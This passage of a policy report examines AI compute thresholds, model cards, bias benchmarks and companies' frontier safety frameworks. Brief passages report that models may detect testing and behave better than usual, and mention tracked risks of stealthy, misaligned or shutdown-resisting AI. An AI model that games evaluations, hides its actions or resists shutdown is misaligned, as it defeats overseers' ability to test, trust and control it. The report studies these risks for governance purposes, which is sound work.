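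The US federal thresholds had little time to change anything before President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, though one biological model had probably crossed the lower threshold for such models. They still expected the order to influence companies, because a firm that had to send the government its test results would not want to admit that it had run no tests.

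European officials have begun using the 10^25 threshold to decide which model developers to question more closely. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. It's too early to tell whether the requests have made any model safer.

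### More models above a fixed line

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models the thresholds would cover in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

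| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

More recent counts are not good enough to test the forecast. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 in May 2026, and that the number had more than doubled. It can't have doubled from Kumar and Manning's figure, which was already about 30 a year earlier and also relied on Epoch's data. The two counts probably differ in which models they include. Steady growth from 30 to the median forecast would have produced about 50 models by May 2026. The newer count is lower, but it suggests slower growth only if both counts used the same rules.

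Neither count is the number of models the EU regulates. Some of the counted models are available only in China, and developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the Commission will probably have many more models to supervise. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

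The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (*Article 51*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has no such commercial interest, also supported a revision.

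Whether the threshold should rise depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from abilities that nobody has seen before, the regulator should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, a fairly stable workload. But a model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers in 2024 can still do so in 2028 unless hospitals have improved their defences, even if better models have appeared. Raising the threshold would release models like it from scrutiny.

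Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise the compute threshold. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which supports lowering it. Cheaper computing brings smaller firms above the threshold, which supports raising it, as would experience showing that models just above it are harmless. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews instead of a single correction.

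### Capability without more training compute

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The EU guidelines don't count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, generates a trillion tokens of text to train a student with 8 billion parameters.

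| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Part of the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 4.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the training text | 8.0 × 10^23 | Only if the text stays private |
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | Yes |

The student model's total is 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer publishes the text, the total falls to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is also below the threshold for a general-purpose model, although the student is the same.

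There are some good reasons to leave the teacher's compute out of a student model's total. A student seldom surpasses its teacher, and if the teacher is on the European market, its developer must already test it. Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would also put hundreds of weak models above the threshold. The risk is greater when the teacher was never on the European market, or when anyone can download the student and remove its safeguards.

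A bigger gap is that training compute excludes the computation used to run the model. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so one the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3.7 × 10^13 operations for a 500-token answer. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning for each of 100 attempts and submits the best one, it uses ten thousand times as much computation. The answer may be much better, but the training compute is still 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

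*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, American and British approaches and finds that none imposes duties based on the computation a model uses to answer. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. That would move the model from ten times the EU's threshold to a tenth of it. Software that gives a model tools and memory can also add to its capability.

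Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this problem. They cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and they suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. They doubt that these methods would let a small model advance several generations, partly because some work better on large models. The estimates predate most of the progress in reasoning models, so they offer limited reassurance now.

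Models below the training compute threshold are the greater concern here, because they may never get an evaluation that lets them reason at length and use tools. Developers have to evaluate what models above the threshold can do, and a good evaluation allows both.

Compute thresholds can miss specialised biological models, which is a problem even for a regulator concerned only with catastrophe. Heim and Koessler note that tools for tasks such as protein structure prediction typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that their abilities depend more on data quality. The revoked American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. The EU Act has no separate threshold, so the Commission would have to learn of a dangerous biological model some other way, and the model might not be general enough to be designated under these rules.

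### The first-filter defence

All these gaps concern the severe risks that compute thresholds are meant to catch. The thresholds also miss harm from small models, such as those that rank job applicants or flag welfare claims for investigation.

Heim and Koessler respond that a compute threshold should not cover such models. They see it as a first filter for choosing which general-purpose models regulators should examine for severe risks, and they think the examination, rather than the threshold, should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare this to the EPA's ecological risk assessments, in which assessors first check whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration and study the site closely only if it does.

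Under this scheme, most AI rules would not depend on training compute. Rules against discrimination in hiring, education and public services would apply to uses of a model, because the discrimination depends on how an organisation uses it. Copyright and privacy rules would cover general-purpose models of every size, and courts would apply ordinary liability and criminal law regardless of how a model was trained.

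This is a good answer to the criticism that compute doesn't measure discrimination, since no one seriously claims that it does. But it depends on the other rules existing and working. The EU has at least enacted such rules. The AI Act's high-risk list covers recruitment tools, AI that public bodies use to decide on benefits, and AI that police use for certain purposes. These systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

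The Commission proposed the list in 2021, before the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models. European legislators therefore identified hiring and welfare as areas of risk before they had a compute threshold, and without waiting for a standard metric of harm. This is evidence against the idea that the compute figure drew their attention away from small models.

Yet the rules tied to a compute threshold took effect before the high-risk duties. Those duties were due in August 2026, the month in which the Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models, but in June the Parliament approved amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for recruitment, welfare and policing systems. For sixteen months, the EU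 will be enforcing the compute-based rules while many of the high-risk duties are not yet in force.

Unfinished technical standards are the official explanation, but they can't be the whole one. As of October, the standards bodies had published only one standard on how companies can comply, covering quality management. But the Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and the rules for those models went ahead with a code of practice instead.

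The AI Office enforces the duties on model developers, while national authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. Holmström and Milgrom recommended separating jobs in this way, but it works only if both enforcers have staff. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national body would serve as their point of contact.

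Politics also contributed to the delay of the high-risk duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers these duties excessive and complains that the amendments only postponed them instead of fixing them. Such opposition would have existed without any compute threshold, so the threshold seems to have had little to do with the delay. It probably did help the other rules start on time, because a developer can quickly work out whether its model exceeds 10^25, while a company that supplies software to an employer may need detailed guidance to know whether its data are good enough.

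The Act has prohibited certain practices, including some forms of predictive policing, since February 2025. General privacy and anti-discrimination laws still apply while the high-risk duties are on hold.

The defence succeeds most clearly for sexual deepfakes. The image generator described in the Commission's guidelines used about 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute that triggers the systemic-risk duties. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A small-time operator adapting such a model to undress people in photographs would use far less.

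The EU's 2026 amendments addressed this harm directly by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The ban took effect on 2 December and covers systems of any size. Legislators did not need a count of deepfakes to write it. It may still be hard to enforce when the operator is anonymous or outside Europe. A separate rule, in force since August, requires people who publish deepfakes to label them, but labelling does little to help the people shown in pornographic ones.

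Outside the EU, fewer rules may cover models that fall below a compute threshold. The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's high-risk list, so people harmed by small models depend largely on state rules and general law. Derek Mobley, for example, had to suspect Workday's software and sue, and was in court for more than three years. The EU's high-risk duties would apply to a supplier before anyone was turned down for a job. Someone who loses benefits after a model flags their claim may never learn that a model was involved.

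A state that adopted only a 10^26 threshold would give no new protection to people harmed by hiring or welfare systems. It would not remove any protection either, so the threshold could be blamed for the gap only if lawmakers treated it as a substitute for rules on hiring or welfare. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has studied measures that could bring more models under regulation, including reach, the number of people who use a model (CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*). The EU already uses a similar threshold for online platforms, which face extra duties above 45 million monthly users. A reach threshold would cover a popular chatbot that needed little compute to train, though only after it had become popular. It would still miss a welfare agency's scoring model, which might have twenty users but be used to decide the claims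 of a million people.

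## Model cards and benchmark scores

When developers release an AI model, they usually publish a model card that describes its uses, limits and test results. If the document covers a whole product, they call it a system card. Laws for the largest models now require some of the contents, mainly on severe risks, but developers choose most of the rest. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the published results instead of running their own tests. If a harm is missing from the card, they may never consider it.

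### The 2019 proposal and a 2026 card

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each model to come with a page or two on who built it, what it was for, and how its developers had tested it. Above all, they wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, such as older women or men with darker skin. Their sample card, for software that detects smiles in photographs, showed that the software wrongly detected smiles on older men more often than on other people.

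An average can hide a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose a face classifier misclassifies 1% of 900 lighter-skinned people and 31% of 100 darker-skinned people. Its overall error rate is 4%, which seems acceptable but doesn't match the rate for either group.

Current cards are much longer and have a different focus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic published it on 1 September and upgraded both versions in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

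| Harm | Coverage in the September card |
|---|---|
| Help with weapons or hacking | Long chapters of tests |
| Child safety, self-harm, disordered eating | Tests |
| Political bias, election integrity | Tests |
| Stereotypes about social groups | One benchmark |
| Uneven quality across languages | Two multilingual benchmarks, and a sentence acknowledging the problem |
| Working conditions of data workers | One paragraph |
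| Privacy | No section, though a paragraph on training data describes what the web crawler avoids |
| Energy, water and carbon | No section |
| Discrimination in hiring or lending | No section |

The paragraph on data workers in Anthropic's model card has two sentences. Anthropic writes that it will work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts include wellness standards. The paragraph doesn't include wages, hours or the number of workers. The same card has 27 pages on the model's welfare. That is far harder to measure than a wage, so difficulty of measurement evidently doesn't stop a developer from reporting on a subject it wants to cover.

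A better excuse for the lack of results by group is that a chatbot is harder to test this way than a smile detector, which does one job on photographs that testers can sort by the subject's age and sex. A chatbot does thousands of jobs, usually without information about who is typing. Testers can still change the name or age on a CV and compare the model's answers, but they have to decide which jobs to test.

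The tests also differ in what follows from a bad result. In the September card's summary, Anthropic ties its findings on biological weapons to safeguards and named capability levels, while it mostly compares results on social harms with those of earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. Anthropic still released the model, which may have been reasonable because overall performance was about the same, but the summary gives no minimum acceptable score.

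### What developers leave out

Reuel and colleagues looked for such gaps across the industry. They collected 186 reports that developers published with their models between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, along with 248 sources that appeared after the models were released. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, such as academics and the operators of public leaderboards.

They scored each report's coverage of seven kinds of social impact from 0 to 3. A report got 0 if it gave no evaluation and 1 for a vague remark, such as that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 for a concrete result without much explanation of the method, and 3 if a reader could understand or repeat the test. For environmental and financial costs, technical details such as the type of chip were enough for a 1, because readers could use them to estimate the costs.

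| Harm | Developer reports with no evaluation | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Labour conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Only 15 developer reports (8.06%) covered labour conditions. Third parties produced nothing on the subject, since outsiders with access to a model can test it for bias but can't learn from it what its developer paid the people who labelled its data.

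Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. This gap exaggerates how careless developers are, because a developer got a zero for every harm it ignored, while a third party was scored only on harms it had chosen to study. The published figures imply that developers averaged about 1.7 on the harms they did cover at release. Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from harms that developers didn't report on, and the rest comes from less detailed reporting.

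The 0.77 also seems to include evaluations that developers published after release. The reports issued with the models averaged about 0.56. Later reports tended to be more thorough, but some came a year or more after release, when customers had already chosen the model.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model is safe. Reuel and colleagues measured how fully developers reported a test, not whether the test was good, so a careful account of a poor benchmark could get a 3. The scoring was fairly consistent, with two people who independently scored the same 390 items agreeing exactly on 85% of them.

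Environmental reporting fell the most. Averages for each year, calculated from the quarterly figures, show the change:

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

New companies that never reported much could account for some of this decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned bias testing only vaguely for its latest release in the data. The bias average recovered to 1.09 in the last quarter, though only 11 models came out that quarter.

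### Why developers report some harms

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people about these patterns in autumn 2025, five of them at for-profit companies. One said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies would rather publish nothing about it than look bad.

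An academic who develops evaluations said companies concentrate on toxic language because their business customers worry that a chatbot that insults people could embarrass them. Bias and unequal performance, the academic said, pose less of a reputational risk. This explanation fits the scores, which developers reported more often for sensitive content than for any other harm. The interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts and those contacts' referrals, so the interviews illustrate motives but don't show how common each one is.

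Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy and labour partly to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is weak for labour, because a developer doesn't need a new benchmark to publish what it pays and how many people it employs through contractors, although it may have to ask its suppliers.

A lack of metrics doesn't explain the decline in environmental reporting. Developers had already shown that they could report energy use or carbon emissions, but many stopped or never started. Companies' priorities changed, and they dropped the metrics from their reports, much as the EPA is now trying to end most greenhouse gas reporting.

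### How one benchmark scores bias

In its September card, Anthropic measures stereotypes with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. It has about 58,000 multiple-choice questions on nine characteristics, including age, race, religion and disability.

A question in the style of BBQ might read, "A 24-year-old and a 70-year-old applied for a job at a software company. Who was bad with computers?" The model can choose either person or reply that it can't tell, which is the correct answer without more information. A second version adds that the 24-year-old was bad with computers, to test whether the model follows evidence that contradicts the stereotype.

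To score the questions that lack information, researchers first look at the answers that name a person:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers naming a person) − 1

The value of *s* is 1 if every such answer follows the stereotype, −1 if every one goes against it, and 0 if they split evenly. The researchers then multiply *s* by the share of questions the model got wrong, so a model that rarely guesses gets a low bias score. Suppose two models each answer 100 of these questions.

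| | "Can't tell" | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer | *s* | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 95 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Guessing model | 60 | 21 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The guessing model picks someone without evidence eight times as often and gives four times as many stereotyped answers, but it gets the lower bias score because its errors nearly cancel out. A card that gives accuracy next to the bias score lets readers notice this. If the developer averaged the scores for all nine characteristics, readers would still miss a second kind of cancelling, because scores of 0.10 on age and −0.10 on religion average to zero.

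BBQ's questions are in English and reflect stereotypes common in the United States. They also ask the model to choose between two people in a made-up story, which is quite different from ranking a thousand job applicants. A model could answer every question correctly and still rank older applicants lower, perhaps because it favours recent qualifications. Someone in Derek Mobley's position would learn almost nothing from the BBQ score of a model used in hiring software.

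The score can also be wrong about the narrow thing it measures. Because the questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then reproduce the answers without being any less biased. Researchers call this contamination. Developers could check for it by searching the training data for test questions, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap between the two.

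A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's software did. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that such detection limits what its alignment tests show. BBQ's repetitive format probably makes it easy to detect. New or secret questions would help with both problems.

### Hundreds of measures, few limits

One academic whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that bias depends so much on context that there are no evaluations for it. But *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 257 computing papers and found 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, including 367 for fairness and 112 for privacy.

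So developers have measures available, at least for these harms, but may lack ones that suit their models. More than half of the 791 measures assess the model itself and over two-fifths assess its output, with some overlap. Only a quarter assess how people interact with the output. Most of the privacy measures examine the data that goes into a system, and some of those were designed for datasets far smaller than a language model's.

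Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that its users experienced. Their example is HONEST, which measures the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive language. A developer whose model scores 2% knows how often it produces such language in the test, but not who would see it, how often, or whether it would hurt them.

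Researchers stated how to interpret the result for only 213 of the measures (27%), and discussed an appropriate threshold for few of those. Without a threshold, a developer can publish a bias score that no one can call a failure.

A rule of thumb in American employment practice is that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. If an employer interviews half of its younger applicants, it should interview at least 40% of the older ones. But a general-purpose model has no selection rate until an employer uses it to select people, so its developer can't report one on a model card. The employer or its software supplier can calculate the rate from real applications. This supports regulating hiring tools by their use, as the EU plans to do.

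The review probably undercounts the measures available now, because Rismani and colleagues searched mainly for papers published by August 2023, before most research on chatbots. It also covers only measures that researchers linked to 11 ethical principles. These limits affect the count of measures more than the lack of a connection between measures and actual harm, since a newer benchmark doesn't automatically provide that connection.

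Measuring harm more directly would usually mean following a model after its release, when the card is already out. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the non-profit Partnership on AI has begun to track what 13 developers publish about their models' effects in use, including research on indicators of social impact.

### Ranking companies by disclosure

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to make developers disclose more by ranking them. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index awards a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, from the energy used in training to its policy on whistleblowers. The third and latest edition came out in December 2025.

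Wan and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Some of that fall comes from changes in the Index. The team replaced many of the questions, made several harder and added four companies it had not scored before. Two of those, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each. But companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that training its model had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It gave no such figure for its 2025 model.

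IBM scored 95. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, earned every point for computing, including those for energy, carbon and water, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned none. Commercial developers can therefore publish these figures, though a company competing to build the most powerful model may have more to lose by revealing how much computing it used.

Earlier editions of the Index had separate questions about unintended harms, such as bias, and deliberate misuse. The 2025 edition combines them under general questions about risk, so a developer could apparently earn the point for evaluating risks by publishing tests for biological weapons and nothing about bias. A company can also score well by fully disclosing bad results, because the Index measures openness, not safety.

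The ranking seems to have changed what companies published, at least for a while. After the first edition in 2023, the team asked developers to submit reports for the second, and those that did made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. Amazon's score rose from 12 to 41. But only seven companies submitted reports for the third edition, half as many as for the second, and several of those that declined cited lack of time or relevance.

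In 2025, the five companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little reason to aim for a high one. Executives responded similarly to the first lists of toxic polluters.

The Index may also have influenced legislation. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the first edition into the EU AI Act's transparency requirements. That is the Index team's own account, but the dates are consistent with it, since the Index appeared in October 2023 and the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

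### Face classifiers after a public audit

Facial analysis provides stronger evidence that published scores change products. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and the paper reported error rates for each combination of sex and skin type. The companies' error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and ranged from about 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women.

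Deborah Raji, one of the nine researchers who proposed model cards, repeated the test with Buolamwini in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos to the companies tested.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
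| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three audited companies had released new versions and greatly reduced the gap. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates close to those in the first audit. General progress in the technology should have improved their systems too, so public criticism of named companies is the most likely explanation for the difference.

The comparison has weaknesses. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether they had been even worse in 2017. The sample of five companies is also small, and the three that Buolamwini and Gebru chose may have been more willing or able to improve. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have tuned its software to them. Testing on new faces would have been a better check on how far the improvement extended.

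The audit met conditions that most scores on a model card don't. It compared named companies on one simple task, gave results by group, and came from outsiders who could repeat it. Errors were also unambiguous, so nobody had to argue over what level of bias was acceptable. The companies could fix much of the problem with better training data, without withdrawing a product or revealing secrets.

But the companies improved what the audit had measured. A lower error rate in guessing someone's sex doesn't show that software will correctly match a face to a police photograph, which is a different task. It also doesn't settle whether a city's police should scan crowds. More accurate software may even make surveillance more attractive, including surveillance of the people for whom the older software was less accurate.

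Governments and companies dealt with some of those uses separately. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its own departments from using facial recognition, whatever its error rate. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year. The audits had given critics evidence of bias, but the protests probably had more influence on the timing.

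## Frontier safety frameworks and the laws built on them

The largest AI developers have written policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that tie the results of certain tests to safeguards. Under these policies, a high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge can delay a release. A developer seldom has to do anything about a poor bias score on a system card. Companies adopted the first frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and lawmakers in Brussels, California and New York have since borrowed from them. The dangers that a few companies chose to track have therefore influenced which dangers the law covers.

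### From a risk category to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers categories of risk such as cybersecurity. For each one, OpenAI works out how a model could contribute to severe harm and how capable it would have to be to do so, then sets two capability levels. A model at the High level would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of danger. OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing such a model, and must halt development until it has decided what safeguards would be adequate.

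In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Testing this by asking novices to make weapons would be unsafe, so OpenAI uses automated tests of related knowledge and skills as a proxy. If a model scores above a preset threshold, experts may investigate with slower methods, including laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

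OpenAI went through these steps in the summer of 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Early tests suggested that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while it trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop it in the middle of a task. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, making it the first OpenAI model to do so in any category. The company released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), after announcing that only a small group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

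This is good evidence that a framework can change what a company does, although the account is OpenAI's own and the framework was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes a two-week pause in some training both to the early evidence about Astra and to the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have alarmed any company. The framework was also out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, but in mid-August 2026 it was still planning a revision.

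### What the companies track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, work in broadly the same way.

| Company | Version | Categories with a capability level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Making known chemical or biological weapons; making new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
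| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; stealth and awareness of its surroundings |

"Misaligned" AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Google's last category concerns the same danger, since a model that can hide its actions could undermine human control.

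All three companies track biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. Only Google tracks manipulation, and Anthropic has no separate level for cyberattacks. None of them has a level for discrimination, privacy or the treatment of data workers. Anthropic points out that its usage policy and its research on social effects deal with other concerns, but no test result in those areas triggers safeguards under its framework.

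OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
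- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm on that scale, or as cheaply, without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to undo it.

Under the second criterion, a risk that OpenAI can't measure doesn't qualify for tracking, however bad it is. The main concern of this report is therefore part of company policy.

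OpenAI's framework no longer sets a capability level for nuclear risk, at least partly because the company could not measure it. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical level. It prioritized nuclear risks in its research because it considered them likely to be substantially more severe, but said that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It also cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining nuclear material. The danger is still governed in other ways, since OpenAI continues to train its models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and governments control both the material and the secrets.

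The duties attached to a category can also weaken while the category stays. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready for the next capability level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

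Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the stricter recommendations alone, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. OpenAI's policy also lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

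### Manipulation, dropped and restored

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk.

OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems it raised needed society-wide solutions. The company still prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and it continued to study persuasion and investigate influence operations, in which people use fake accounts or similar methods to sway public opinion. But persuasion no longer had a capability level, so the result of a persuasion test could not delay a release under the framework.

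That decision seems to fit the rival explanation, that priorities determine the metric rather than the reverse. OpenAI had been testing for persuasion, and it gave severity as the reason for the change. Its judgement about which harms mattered came first, and the tests lost their role as a result.

Three months later, in July 2025, the EU took the opposite view in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer must assess if it signs the safety chapter and has a systemic-risk model. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer must test for each risk, decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and reduce it if not.

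Google added manipulation to its own framework that September. It was concerned about models people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and it had developed new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under the current version, a model that reaches the framework's level for manipulation cannot go on general release until Google has reviewed the remaining risk. The review must include a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough.

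Google still calls the manipulation level exploratory. The level doesn't specify how many people a model would have to influence or by how much, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a model had reached it. The levels for weapons and cyberattacks have no such figures either, but a tester can at least check whether a break-in worked. A change in someone's beliefs is harder to detect and to trace to the model.

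OpenAI brought manipulation back in a second framework, announced on 28 May to explain how it meets its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Code's four risks but sets capability tiers only for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Each of these has three tiers, though most of the loss-of-control tiers are provisional. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks.

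The law evidently brought manipulation back as a category, since OpenAI's voluntary framework still leaves it out. But without a capability tier, the company has no stated point at which manipulation would stop a release. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence operations, because a hundred coordinated accounts are easier to recognise than one persuasive paragraph. However, monitoring starts only once people are using the model, and it will mostly find the campaigns that OpenAI knows how to look for.

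### How company categories entered law

GovAI, an AI policy research group, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The overlap in categories supports this. But the EU included manipulation just after OpenAI had dropped it, which shows that officials did not simply copy a list.

The Code also requires developers to look beyond its four named risks. The *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a policy that the evaluation group METR hosts on its website, therefore covers the four and adds a search for other risks specific to each model. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk allows this wider search, since it sets no minimum number of deaths and includes harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. A developer could therefore treat many small harms as a systemic risk, though nothing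 as specific as the list of four prompts it to do so.

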